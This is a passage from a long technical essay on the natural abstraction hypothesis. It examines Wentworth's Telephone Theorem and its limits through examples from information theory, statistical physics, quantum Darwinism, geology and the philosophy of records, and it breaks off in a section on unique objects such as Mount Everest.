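Wentworth's most formal statement of the theorem, in a comment under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) "with probability 1 in the limit". Chan, Lang and Jenner point out in the appendix to *Natural Abstractions* that this is easy to misread as saying that the equation fails less and less often. With the strings, it fails in every generation, but by a shrinking amount. Their own proof shows that the lists of probabilities converge, which is enough for the purpose.

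Another reader objected that real conversations differ from the party game, because someone who mishears a sentence can ask for it again a week later. That is true, but the layer then has to include the speaker's memory, which shows how much a layer can contain. If information comes back, it must have been somewhere in every layer in between, and the theorem still applies.

### One summary for every direction

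The theorem has an awkward feature. The surviving information depends on which nested layers the observer chooses, and there are many ways to wrap a kitchen. In 2022 Wentworth combined it with resampling to remove this dependence. If two layers that don't overlap both determine some quantity, redrawing a variable in one layer can't change it, because the other layer still fixes its value. So any quantity that travels for ever through some sequence of layers also survives resampling. He concluded that a single summary F, containing everything that resampling conserves, is enough for all sequences at once:

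I(B₁; Bₙ | F) → 0 as n grows

where B₁, B₂, … is any infinite sequence of nested layers that don't overlap. For the gear, F would be its rotation speed, and far-apart patches would be independent given that speed.

The argument that such quantities survive resampling is sound when the constraints are exact. The conclusion about independence needs further argument, because knowing a quantity calculated from the whole system can make independent parts dependent, as knowing the exact total energy does for regions of a gas. Wentworth's proof sketch rules this out with the claim that the resampled system keeps the original's local structure once its starting state is known. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported in 2023 that Wentworth had told them his proof of that claim was wrong. The extension is therefore a conjecture.

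### Copies of copies

Even the original theorem allows the surviving information to be zero. Suppose a row of clerks copies the result of a coin toss, each from the previous clerk's record and each with a 10% chance of error. As with the redrawn coin and record, each copy multiplies the correlation with the original toss by 0.8, so after 20 copies it is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012. The twentieth record matches the toss 50.6% of the time and carries about 0.0001 bits about it. The system is local, since each clerk deals only with the neighbours on either side, but the only constraint that survives is a constant, which carries no information.

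At the other extreme, the clerks might copy a million-bit message without errors. The theorem still holds, but the "summary" that survives is the whole message. The theorem doesn't determine how much information survives.

A tree of clerks does better than a row, because the number of copies grows. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, studied a random bit that travels from the root of a tree down its edges, each of which flips it with probability ε. They asked whether someone who sees every value at level n can still work out the root when n is very large. Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov had settled the question for regular trees in 1995, and Evans and colleagues extended the answer to trees in general, with a method that weights each value by the electric current that would flow to it from the root. If every vertex has two children, the root stays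 recoverable exactly when

2(1 − 2ε)² > 1

Each generation doubles the number of copies and multiplies each copy's squared correlation with the root by (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. Information about the root survives if the product of these two factors, 2(1 − 2ε)², is greater than 1. The product is 1.28 with 10% errors and 0.72 with 20% errors, and it equals 1 at an error rate of about 14.6%.

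The number of heads at level 20 has a correlation of 0.66 with the root if the error rate is 10%, but only 0.025 if the rate is 20%. At a 10% error rate, the correlation never falls below 0.66 however deep the tree goes, which is enough to guess the root correctly at least 72% of the time.

Wentworth suspected that constraints which become exact only in the limit always work by averaging out independent errors, as the strings do. When the copies take two values, counting the values at a distant level detects the root whenever any method can. But *Information flow on trees*, by Mossel and Peres, gives examples with other kinds of copying in which these counts carry no information about the root, while the full arrangement of the values does. This counts against the simplest version of Wentworth's guess, though a more sophisticated average might still work.

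Information about the root that survives on a tree is also far from redundant across the parts of a level. The two halves of a level descend from the root's two children, which at an error rate of 10% disagree 18% of the time and share only 0.32 bits. The halves can't share more than the children do, so no one-bit latent can be nearly determined by each half. If the level is divided into 1,024 blocks, each descended from one vertex in the tenth generation, no block carries as much as 0.01 bits about the root, even if it contains millions of values. Most of the surviving information is therefore in the level as a whole, not in any one block.

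### Grids that correct their errors

A tree needs an enormous number of copies of the original bit because each vertex has only one parent, so it can't correct errors in what it receives. Vertices with several parents can correct some of them. In *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020) describe their earlier results on random networks where each vertex takes the majority of three or more noisy inputs. If the noise is low enough, the original bit can remain recoverable with layers that grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the depth. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about seven, so a layer at depth 1,000 needs a modest multiple of seven vertices, while a binary tree has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ at that depth.

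Ordinary space is arranged more like a grid than like a random network. In the grid that Makur and colleagues analysed, the source sits at a corner, layer k has k + 1 vertices, and each interior vertex combines two noisy inputs by the same fixed rule. They proved that nobody can recover the source from very distant layers, however low the noise, if the rule is AND (output 1 only when both inputs are 1) or XOR (output 1 only when exactly one is). Their proof for NAND, the opposite of AND, is incomplete, but their numerical evidence suggests the same result. They conjecture that no single rule used at every interior vertex allows recovery on a two-dimensional grid, but that some rule does at low noise in three dimensions or more.

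One of the grid's dimensions can stand for time. A two-dimensional grid is then a row of cells that update at regular steps based on their neighbours, and a three-dimensional grid is a plane of such cells. Andrei Toom found a rule that lets a plane store information despite errors. Each cell takes the majority of three values: its own, its northern neighbour's and its eastern neighbour's. If errors turn a square of cells from 0 to 1 in a plane of zeros, the cell at the square's north-eastern corner has zeros to its north and east, so it switches back. The two cells next to it switch back at the following step, and the square continues to shrink diagonally. A 10 by 10 square is gone after 19 steps if no new errors occur, and at low noise the rule repairs errors faster than they build up.

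In a row of cells, the same kind of voting fails. If each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, a stretch of two or more wrong cells stays as it is, because the cell at its edge has one wrong neighbour and one right one, so its own value decides the vote. A rule that uses only nearby cells can't determine which side of the edge is wrong. This is the intuition behind the "positive rates conjecture", that simple noisy rows always lose the information about their starting state. Gács later constructed a row that keeps this information. Makur and colleagues point out that the known exceptions need either far more states per cell or rules that vary across space and time.

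Toom's plane has the redundancy that the tree lacks. If every cell starts at 0, any large block is still mostly zeros much later, so a reader can recover the starting value from any such block. The rule is just as local as copying down a row of clerks, but the second dimension lets it correct mistakes by majority vote.

### A magnet above and below its critical temperature

A similar contrast appears in physics in the Ising model, which Ernst Ising solved for a line of atoms in the 1920s. In the two-dimensional version, each atom on a square grid points up or down. Only neighbours interact, and each neighbouring pair has energy −J if the two atoms agree and +J if they don't. The probability of an arrangement follows the Boltzmann distribution.

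A line of such atoms is mathematically equivalent to a row of clerks. At a temperature of 0.91 (in units of J/k), neighbouring atoms disagree 10% of the time, so two atoms 20 places apart have a correlation of 0.012. On a square grid at the same temperature, only about one atom in 6,200 points against the majority, so even distant atoms almost always agree. Reversing a stretch of a line breaks two bonds however long the stretch is, so long reversed stretches are common. Reversing a 10 by 10 block of a grid breaks 40 bonds, which makes it extremely unlikely.

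The grid keeps a common direction only if it is cold enough. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives the critical temperature as 2/ln(1 + √2), or 2.269. Below it, the average direction of the atoms, with up as +1 and down as −1, is +m or −m with equal probability, where

m = (1 − 1/sinh⁴(2J/kT))^(1/8)

At a temperature of 2.0 this gives m = 0.911. Each atom then points with the majority 95.6% of the time, so observing one atom leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the magnet's direction. Correlations between the atoms' deviations from the average fade over about 2.2 atomic spacings, so widely separated atoms are almost independent given the magnet's direction. The majority of nine such atoms is wrong about twice in 100,000 cases. A block of 100 by 100 atoms averages within about 0.01 of either +0.911 or −0.911, which leaves practically no doubt about the direction.

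The direction of the magnet is therefore a very good natural latent over large, well-separated blocks. It is one bit, it can be read from any block, and the blocks are nearly independent given it. Adjacent blocks still share details along their common edge.

At a temperature of 3.0 the interactions are the same, but the magnet no longer has an overall direction. The correlation between two atoms 20 places apart in a row is less than one in 10,000, and distant blocks share only the parameters of the model. An observer who doesn't know the temperature can still estimate it to within about 2% from a 100 by 100 block, by counting how many neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions. For an observer who does know the temperature, the natural latent is a constant, as it is for a gas on a thermostat.

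The time that resampling needs to erase information can also grow exponentially with the width of a finite system, as it does in the magnet. Before redrawing can reverse a whole grid at a temperature of 2.0, the grid has to pass through states with two long boundaries between up and down regions. If the grid's opposite edges are joined and each side has L atoms, the probability of such a state falls roughly as exp(−0.456L), and the waiting time grows roughly as exp(0.456L). This factor is about 100 for L = 10, so the magnet loses its direction fairly quickly, but about 10²⁰ for L = 100, so the magnet keeps its direction for longer than anyone could run the process.

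### Charge inside a closed surface

In the magnet, any large piece of a layer is as good as the whole layer. The Telephone Theorem doesn't require this, and electric charge is a case where a large piece isn't enough. By Gauss's law, the total electric flux out of a closed surface, which measures how much of the field passes through it, is proportional to the charge inside. If several spheres surround a charged marble, with no other charge between one sphere and the next, the total flux through each is the same, so measuring it over any whole sphere gives the charge. This constraint is exact and deterministic, and it holds at any distance.

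Suppose the marble carries 1 nanocoulomb and the first sphere has a radius of 1 metre. The marble's field at the sphere is 9.0 volts per metre, pointing outwards. A second charge of 100 nanocoulombs is then placed 11 metres from the marble. At the nearest point of the sphere, 10 metres from the new charge, the new field is also 9.0 volts per metre but points inwards, so the two fields cancel and a small patch there has no flux. At the opposite point the fields add up to 15.2 volts per metre. The total flux over the sphere does not change, because the outside charge adds as much flux on one side as it takes away on the other.

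An observer who measures the flux through one patch without knowing what lies outside can't tell whether there is a charged marble inside. The flux through the patch is zero in this case, and it would also be zero if there were no charges anywhere. In principle, someone who knew the field throughout a small region with perfect precision could extend it mathematically around the sphere, but the smallest measurement error would ruin the result.

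Whether the charge is redundant depends on how the observer divides the system. If each whole sphere is one chunk, every chunk determines the charge, and strong redundancy holds exactly. If the chunks are patches of spheres, weak redundancy still holds, because an observer who loses one patch can use a different sphere. The charge therefore survives the 2022 resampling test, which discards one chunk at a time, even though no single patch determines it. In a gas at equilibrium, by contrast, a patch of a layer is enough to estimate the temperature, because collisions have evened out the energy along the layer as well as across the layers.

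### How much was proven?

In 2022 Wentworth wrote that the leading claim of his hypothesis was now "basically proven" for worlds with local laws. The claim is that a summary much smaller than the system itself can hold the information about the system that matters far away. He set conditions, including that his proofs held up, and acknowledged that he hadn't yet dealt with the size of the summary.

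Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the central claim was about the size of the summary. They agreed that the universe does seem to allow small summaries, but thought the evidence for this came from examples, not from the theorems. Their appendix illustrates the point with chains that lose no information. They also objected to the reliance on infinite distances, where few everyday concepts would survive. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it reaches another galaxy.

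Wentworth largely agreed. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" and had assumed, from his experience of physics, that deterministic constraints would be few. He now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". He also accepted that finite approximations were the right goal, and later said they were harder than he had expected. His slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* already gave the more defensible version, in which people find small summaries empirically and science depends on finding them often. In one calculation in the slides, the separate patterns in which variables vary together have strengths starting with 598,000, 121 and 0.19. A single number would capture nearly all of that variation, but this is a result about one system.

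Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had hoped to find something similar, and he too had started from the predictability of energy in a gas. *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) describes his attempt to apply the resampling version of the theorem to windows. He found an infinite example in which the mutual information differed from the limit of its values in finite versions of the same system. In such cases, a theorem about the infinite system can't be relied on for large finite ones, and there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth had told him that the field was at an early stage and the mathematics "merely suggestive", but Soares still felt that Wentworth had oversold it.

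This criticism of the theorem is right. The magnet's direction is conserved only in the infinite grid, but that result is still informative about a 100 by 100 grid because there is an estimate of how the direction's lifetime grows with grid size. Repairing the Telephone Theorem would require a similar estimate, which it lacks.

Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch a finite version that Wentworth described to them, which doesn't need layers. Suppose a quantity Y has 10 bits of entropy, and a thousand variables may carry information about it. We remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses add up to at most 10 bits, so at some stage removing any one variable loses at most 0.01 bits, and the remaining variables are nearly redundant about Y. This version has the same limitation as the row of clerks. If ten variables hold one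 bit of Y each and the others hold nothing, ten removals eliminate all the information about Y, and the remaining 990 variables are redundant only because none of them was informative.

Like Lang, Soares noticed that Wentworth's theorems assume a short summary without showing that one exists, which seems to me the deepest problem. Even if a small latent makes distant things independent, there may be no easy way to work out what one local observation reveals about it. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and that he had been confusing the two. The tree and the charge are both examples of this gap. The root of the tree is one bit and the charge is one number, but a small piece of a layer gives almost no information about either.

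The newer theory of natural latents avoids the infinite limit, but it requires redundancy as a condition, so whether physical systems meet that condition is still an open question.

Locality guarantees that influence passes through layers, that information about the source can't increase from one layer to the next, and that any information that survives indefinitely can be calculated from each distant layer. It doesn't guarantee that any information survives, that the surviving information is small, or that one patch is enough to find it. Those require an additional mechanism, such as a conservation law for energy or charge, boundaries that take energy to form in a cold magnet, majority votes in Toom's plane, or an event that leaves many records of itself. In Wentworth's gear, the stiffness of the metal forces each patch to turn with its neighbours. Honey interacts just as locally as steel,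 but it isn't stiff, so a stirred jar of it has no single rotation speed.

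## Scattered light and an asteroid impact: why past events leave many traces

An event can create redundancy by leaving traces in many separate places. Light bouncing off a speck of dust leaves such traces, and the asteroid that hit Earth at the end of the Cretaceous period left them across the whole planet. These traces only have to last, whereas the regions of a gas have to keep exchanging energy to stay in agreement and the cells of Toom's plane have to keep correcting errors.

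### How light records a position

Suppose a grain of dust is at one of two nearby points, A or B, with equal probability. A photon, or particle of light, that scatters off the grain leaves with a slightly different wave depending on where the grain was. If A and B are much closer together than the wavelength of the light, the difference is so small that one photon gives almost no evidence. But photons don't disturb each other, so each adds its own weak evidence, and enough of them together show where the grain was. Each photon is like one of the clerks who make faulty records of a coin toss, but its record is much less reliable than any clerk's.

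Quantum mechanics also allows the grain to be in a superposition of A and B, in which it has no definite position and the two possibilities can interfere like overlapping waves. Each scattered photon weakens the interference, a process called decoherence. The physicist Wojciech Zurek realised that the same process fills the surroundings with copies of the grain's position. He named the idea quantum Darwinism because only states that survive contact with the surroundings, such as definite positions, can leave many copies. Zurek writes in his review *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) that photons supply the vast majority of the data people acquire, although eyes intercept only a small fraction of them. Two people looking at a tree catch different photons but agree on where it stands.

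Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how much information about the grain's position a given share of the photons contains. Their grain starts in an equal superposition of A and B, so its position amounts to 1 bit, and light like the Sun's reaches it from a single direction. Let t be the time the light has been shining and τ the decoherence time, which measures how quickly the interference dies out. Once t is much longer than τ, a share f of the photons (less than half) contains about

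I(f) ≈ 1 − 0.72 · exp(−f t/τ) bits

The table shows what their full formula gives after 100 decoherence times.

| Share of the photons | Information about the grain's position, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.72 |
| 2% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.995 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 1.28 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

The long flat stretch around 1 bit is the plateau. The first few per cent of the photons provide nearly all the information about the position, and the rest only repeat it. The second bit, above the plateau, concerns the interference between A and B, and only someone who had captured almost every photon could read it.

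The redundancy number is the number of separate fragments of the surroundings that each provide nearly all of the information. If f_δ is the smallest share that provides all but a fraction δ of it, then

R_δ = 1/f_δ ≈ (t/τ) / ln(1/(2δ ln 2))

After 100 decoherence times, R is about 50 if each fragment may lack 10% of the information, and about 23 if it may lack only 1%. R keeps growing in proportion to time.

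In natural-latent terms, the fragments are the chunks and the grain's position is the latent. The photons are independent given the position, so mediation holds. With 50 chunks, each leaves at least 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the position, and with 20 chunks of 5% each, that minimum falls to about 0.005 bits. The position is therefore a good approximate natural latent over large enough fragments. In quantum Darwinism, researchers start with the grain's position and count its copies, whereas in the theory of natural latents they start with the chunks and look for what they share.

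Riedel and Zurek estimated that a grain 1 micrometre across leaves about 100 million copies of its position after a microsecond of sunlight. That can't be right, because sunlight delivers only about 5,000 photons per microsecond to a disc 1 micrometre wide, and each copy needs at least one photon. The estimate apparently comes from a formula in which the rate of copying rises with the sixth power of the grain's radius, which is true only for grains much smaller than the wavelength of the light, about half a micrometre for sunlight. Sunlight still makes many copies of the grain's position, since a second of it brings about 5 billion photons, enough for 50 million copies even if each takes a hundred photons.

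In *Redundant Records of the Past*, Strasberg (2026) criticises such calculations for a related reason. The calculations assume that both the grain and the distance between A and B are much smaller than the wavelength, which for visible light means smaller than a virus. The light then carries the information in tiny phase shifts, which human eyes can't detect. A larger object also affects the light's colour, brightness and direction, which people can see. Redundancy in the surroundings is therefore not enough for people to agree on what they see, because they must also be able to read the copies.

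The light's direction also matters. If equally bright light reaches the grain from every side, the photons' directions are already completely random, so scattering only replaces one random direction with another. Riedel and Zurek found that no redundant copies form in this case. The interference still dies out, so a grain can lose its quantum behaviour without leaving a readable record of its position. They consider perfectly even light very unnatural and expect any realistic unevenness to restore most of the redundancy.

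### Experiments with artificial photons

Nobody can collect and measure all the photons that scatter off a real grain, so experimenters build small systems whose surroundings they can measure completely. Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, used qubits, which are two-state devices that can also be in a superposition of both states. In their larger design, two linked qubits represented the grain and ten others represented the photons. A controlled operation rotated each of the ten by a random angle that depended on the state of the pair.

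The random angles made each outer qubit an imperfect record. Averaged over the range of angles, a simple reading of one outer qubit would be wrong 18% of the time, even with faultless equipment. A majority vote of nine would be wrong only about 1.3% of the time, so the outer qubits work much like the clerks.

Zhu and colleagues measured the outer qubits and reconstructed the state of the central pair for each result. These states varied widely with two outer qubits but clustered around the two definite states with ten. Someone can identify the right cluster from only some of the outer qubits by checking whether zeros or ones are more common, and the answer becomes clearer as the number of qubits read grows from two to eight.

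Their smaller design measured the plateau directly. It used one qubit as the system, four to record it, and another four to disturb the recorders by an adjustable amount. With no disturbance, a single recorder had close to the full bit of information about the system, and a second and third added almost nothing. The redundancy number was therefore about four, one for each recorder. All four together had about 1.83 bits, compared with 2 in theory.

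According to Zhu and colleagues, the experiments of 2018 and 2019 showed only limited signs of quantum Darwinism because they used special starting states or very small surroundings. The new results are much clearer, but the experimenters chose operations that copy the state of the centre into each outer qubit. The results therefore confirm what such copying produces, but not how often it happens in nature. Strasberg argues that very few natural systems interact in exactly this way, since most also exchange energy with their surroundings until they reach the same temperature.

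### Copies that outlast the original

Quantum Darwinism counts copies of a system's present state, but most records are of a state that no longer exists. A dinosaur bone is evidence that dinosaurs lived in the past. The cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that fills the sky, shows the universe as it was about 13.5 billion years ago.

Strasberg illustrates the difference with a model of light in a leaky cavity. A central oscillator interacts with 1,000 others and starts in a superposition of two opposite swings. For a while, a small fragment of the 1,000 provides nearly all the information about the central oscillator's present state. But the central oscillator loses energy and comes to rest whichever way it started, so there is nothing left to learn about its present state, and the plateau disappears. The information in the same fragments about which way it was swinging at the start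 doesn't fade.

He therefore defines redundancy for past events. Let X be which event happened and R_F the readings that an observer takes now from a fragment F. X is redundantly recorded if

I(X; R_F) ≈ H(X)

for every sufficiently large fragment, including fragments that are only a small part of the surroundings. This is strong redundancy over the fragments. Strasberg doesn't require the fragments to be independent once the event is known, so X can satisfy his definition without being a natural latent. Ash from one eruption may settle on two neighbouring valleys, for example. Both record the eruption, but they also share the direction of the wind that day, which knowing about the eruption doesn't explain.

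He also distinguishes two ways redundancy arises. The surroundings may copy a system's state repeatedly, as light does when it scatters off a grain, or a single event may be large enough to affect many things at once. In some light detectors, absorbing one photon sets off a chain of reactions that ends in a strong electric current, and by then the photon no longer exists.

### An asteroid in the clay

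The asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, is an example of a large event. Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues proposed it in 1980, years before geologists linked it to a buried crater in Mexico. They had found unusually high levels of the metal iridium in rock from exactly that time in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand. Geologists have since found the iridium-rich layer at many other places, on land and beneath the sea.

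The size of the asteroid explains why the layer is so widespread. Iridium is very rare in Earth's crust, and a typical stony meteorite contains roughly 10,000 times as much of it as the same mass of crustal rock. If the material from an asteroid 10 kilometres wide settled evenly over the planet, the layer would be only about 1 millimetre thick, but it would contain as much iridium as 10 metres of crustal rock. A geologist who sampled the right few centimetres would almost certainly detect it. An asteroid 10 metres wide would have a billionth of the volume, and its layer would contain only as much iridium as 10 nanometres of crustal rock, which would be impossible to detect worldwide.

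Real sites are less reliable than this calculation suggests, because erosion removes layers and some rocks contain iridium for other reasons. Suppose a geologist initially thinks that an impact is as likely as not. If there was one, any given site has a 60% chance of preserving a detectable layer, and if there wasn't, it has a 1% chance of showing a similar layer by accident. Finding the layer at one site raises the probability of an impact to 98%, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 29%. On average, a single site leaves 0.64 bits of uncertainty, so strong redundancy over single sites fails. Ten sites together leave only about 0.013 bits. This is true of any ten sites, so with many sites the impact is a good approximate natural latent over groups of ten.

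The calculation assumes mediation, meaning that the sites are independent once the geologist knows whether there was an impact. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used the term "fork" for this pattern, in which a common cause explains an association between separate events. Without knowing whether there was an impact, a geologist would expect any two sites both to have the layer 18% of the time, about twice as often as if the sites were unrelated. The impact explains all of this association. A fork can still lack redundancy, because neither event has to be enough to identify the cause.

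Reichenbach thought that such forks usually open towards the future. Separate events that share a common cause are often associated, while events that share a later effect usually aren't. This is why geologists look to the past to explain similar layers in Italy and New Zealand, but it doesn't explain why the past and future differ in this way.

### Do traces determine what happened?

David Lewis proposed in 1979 that what comes after an event overdetermines it. On his account, an event typically leaves many separate sets of traces, and each set, together with the laws of nature, is enough to establish that the event happened. Few comparable sets exist before the event. This is the strongest possible form of redundancy, because each set determines the event without error. If Lewis is right, the clay at a single site rules out any history without an impact.

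Adam Elga objected in 2001 that the laws don't allow such an inference. The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so someone could in principle calculate the past from the exact state of the world today. In that calculation, the iridium atoms would leave the clay, rise into the air and reassemble into an asteroid, which would require a vast number of atoms to move in precise coordination. If we moved a few atoms slightly before starting, the coordination would fail, and the calculation would typically lead back to a more disordered past with no impact. The layer at one site, together with the laws, is therefore consistent with there having been no asteroid. Elga made the same point using an egg in a frying pan.

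However, redundancy only requires that such accidental histories be extremely improbable, which depends on the probabilities the observer starts with. David Albert, working with Barry Loewer, explains these probabilities by assuming that the early universe had very low thermodynamic entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a given large-scale state. Given this assumption, an asteroid is a far more likely explanation of the clay than a vast coincidence among atoms. *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) describes Albert's argument that a record is informative only if the recording device began in a known "ready state". But knowing that it did would seem to require an earlier record, and so on without end. Albert stops the regress by treating the low-entropy beginning of the universe as the ultimate ready state.

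Natural latents also depend on the assumption that the past had low entropy, although their definitions don't mention it. If an observer gave every microscopic past equal probability, histories in which the traces arose by chance would dominate, and the impact would no longer link the evidence at different sites. It is also hard to use records to prove that the past had low entropy, because reading them already relies on that assumption. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that arguments about memory, the low-entropy past and the growth of entropy can easily become circular in this way.

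### From a ready state to a trace

Rovelli (2020) asked in *Memory and entropy* what physical conditions are enough to produce traces when nobody leaves them on purpose. In his model, heavy balls fly around a room in which pendulums hang almost still. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum, which swings for a while before friction stops it. Anyone who sees a pendulum swinging widely can infer that a ball hit it recently, but not that one is about to.

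Three conditions are enough:

- The balls and pendulums must interact rarely, so that they don't reach a common temperature during the period in question.
- The balls must start with more energy on average than the pendulums, which makes them hotter in the thermodynamic sense.
- The pendulums must take longer to settle than the trace needs to last.

If both groups had the same temperature, pendulums would pass energy to balls as often as they received it, and a swinging pendulum would not be evidence of anything. Similarly, light that reaches a dust grain equally from all sides, at the temperature of the surroundings, is in equilibrium and leaves no copies of the grain's position. Sunlight is out of equilibrium because the Sun is hot and the rest of the sky is dark.

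In his *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli states that fixing an amount of information I in a trace requires entropy to rise by about kI, where k is Boltzmann's constant and I is in natural units. For one bit, this is about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Making a million copies of one bit would produce about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat at room temperature, so little that thermodynamics rarely limits redundancy in practice.

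The 2020 paper also gives an upper limit on the information that a memory can hold:

I < [C (T_e − T_m)² / (k T_e T_m)] · (1 − exp(−τ_m/τ_em))

C is the memory's heat capacity, and T_e and T_m are the temperatures of its surroundings and of the memory. τ_m is how long a trace lasts, and τ_em is how long the memory takes to reach the temperature of its surroundings. For a gram of water at 290 K in surroundings at 310 K, with τ_em a hundred times τ_m, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁹ bits. The formula doesn't show how much of this capacity holds anything useful, or whether more than one part holds the same information.

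Rovelli's conditions therefore explain records better than they explain redundancy. Each collision moves one pendulum, and when that pendulum stops, the trace is gone. Redundancy also requires the event to affect many separate memories, either because the event is large, like the asteroid impact, or because many photons hit the object, as when sunlight falls on a grain.

Wolpert and Kipper dispute the role that Albert and Loewer give to entropy. In Albert and Loewer's account, a melting block of ice holds more information about its past than its future because its entropy is rising. But most systems people learn from are on Earth, which takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so their entropy need not rise. People also know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now, although the entropy of the weather hardly changes.

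In their view, the asymmetry comes from the process that prepares the memory. A tide smooths a beach, and someone later sees a single line of footprints. The smoothing raises the total entropy of the water and sand but leaves the pattern on the surface almost perfectly predictable. Because this smooth "ready state" came before the footprints, the footprints are evidence of a walk that happened in between. The ready state can also be disordered. If some stones on the floor of a cave spell "Help!", their ready state was a random scatter, which has higher entropy than the message. This is consistent with Rovelli, who claims only that his conditions are sufficient. In the case of the asteroid, the steady settling of mud that contains little iridium prepares the sea floor, as the tide prepares the beach.

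Some memories work in both directions. A program that models part of a system can calculate earlier and later states from its present one if it has the rules and the other relevant conditions. Weather forecasts work this way. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* explains that forecasts need precise worldwide measurements and a lot of computation, and still become unreliable after about a week. A written record of yesterday's weather needs neither and can last for thousands of years.

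*On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2013) discusses how a coincidence can also look like a memory of the future. If someone sets a meter in advance to match a particular sequence of events, its readings will agree with those events, but they would have been wrong if the events had been slightly different. Mlodinow and Brun therefore require that a memory be able to record more than one possible outcome. The clay meets this condition because a larger asteroid would have left more iridium in it.

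### How traces fade

Even a trace that forms reliably can disappear. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) studied how much can be inferred about the past from the present as the gap between them grows. In their example, a system has two states, 0 and 1. If it was in state 0 one step ago, it has a 96% probability of being in state 0 now, and if it was in state 1, it has a 98% probability of being in state 1 now. Finding it in state 0 is therefore 48 times as probable if it was in state 0 one step ago as if it was in state 1.

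If the same step repeats, this ratio falls to 9.3 after five steps and 7.7 after six, just below 8, which Sober and Steel mention as a common threshold for strong evidence. After 50 steps it is 1.14. If the step probabilities never change and every state can eventually lead to every other, the information falls exponentially towards zero. Their theorem applies to gases, to evolving populations, and to fossils whose decay follows such rules.

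Branching slows the loss. If one ancestor had 450 lines of descendants that each changed independently for 50 steps, their present states together would typically be strong evidence of the ancestor's state. 45,000 independent lines would form about 100 such groups, so the ancestor's state would be redundant over them. In real family trees, though, many lines share more recent ancestors, so they aren't independent given the original ancestor's state. Whether branching is enough to make up for copying errors then depends on a threshold like the one for trees of clerks.

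How fast a trace fades also depends on whether different starting points lead to the same end. Suppose all 100 members of a population now have trait A, and there are no new mutations. If the trait spread by chance alone, this outcome is ten times as probable if 50 members had the trait originally than if five did. If the trait gives its bearers an advantage of about 10%, the ratio falls to 2.4, because a useful trait tends to spread however rare it was at first. If it gives them a disadvantage of about 10%, the ratio rises to about 190. Sober and Steel connect this with Darwin's remark that useful features are poor evidence of ancestry. For example, whales and fish both have fins because fins help them swim, not because they inherited them from a common finned ancestor.

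Many traces never form. Strasberg cites estimates that between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals left a fossil that people have recovered. The species is therefore far better recorded than almost any of its members. Sober and Steel add that a fossil may belong to a relative of living species rather than an ancestor, and that it usually preserves bones or shells but not molecules or behaviour.

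Other traces survive where nobody can reach them. Riedel and Zurek note that photons that have scattered off a grain keep their records of its position forever. But light that left a grain on a windowsill a year ago and escaped into space is now a light year away. The grain's position last year is still redundant if the chunks are all the photons in the universe, but probably not if they are the things people on Earth can examine. For a concept to be natural for a group of observers, the copies must be in chunks those observers can reach.

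Carol Cleland argued in 2002 that historical science can succeed despite these losses. Historical scientists can't rerun an impact, but they can look for what she called a smoking gun, a trace that clearly favours one explanation over its rivals. Past events typically leave many more traces than anyone needs, so losing most of them often does no harm. This seems right for the asteroid, since ten sites were enough in the example and ten would remain if 99% of a thousand usable sites vanished.

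Her argument is weaker for small events and for those whose traces all decay together. If the same process threatens every trace, a thousand traces may not last much longer than ten. The argument also applies only to facts that the traces share. The iridium layer shows that a great deal of iridium settled in many places at about the same time, but some geologists proposed that volcanoes had released it. Shocked quartz, a mineral whose crystals show damage from extreme pressure, was better evidence of an impact because volcanic eruptions aren't known to produce it. If the chunks include only iridium measurements, the natural latent is a worldwide fall of iridium. The latent is an asteroid impact only if the chunks also include evidence such as the quartz.

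## Mount Everest, the Wow! signal and species known from one specimen

The asteroid impact happened once, but it left iridium at many sites, so geologists in different countries can learn about the same event. Other unique things seem harder for the criterion to handle. There is only one Mount Everest. Astronomers have recorded the Wow! signal, a burst of radio waves from 1977, only once. Biologists know some species from a single dead specimen. If a natural concept needs many instances, as the example of pencils suggests, there can be no natural concept of any of these things. That would be a serious gap in the criterion, because people who have never met easily agree on which mountain Everest is.

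However, the many chunks that the definitions require need not come from different instances. Of the examples in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, only the pencils and the genomes come from separate members of a kind. The patches of metal all belong to one gear, and the measurements are all of one stick. A unique thing can therefore have a natural latent if observers have several sources that share information about it.

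### Many views of one mountain

In 1955 the Survey of India put Everest's height at 8,848 metres, using angles its surveyors measured to the summit from stations tens of kilometres away. In 2020 China and Nepal announced a height of 8,848.86 metres, based partly on data from satellite receivers their teams carried to the top. The two results agree to within about a metre, although different people obtained them by different methods 65 years apart.

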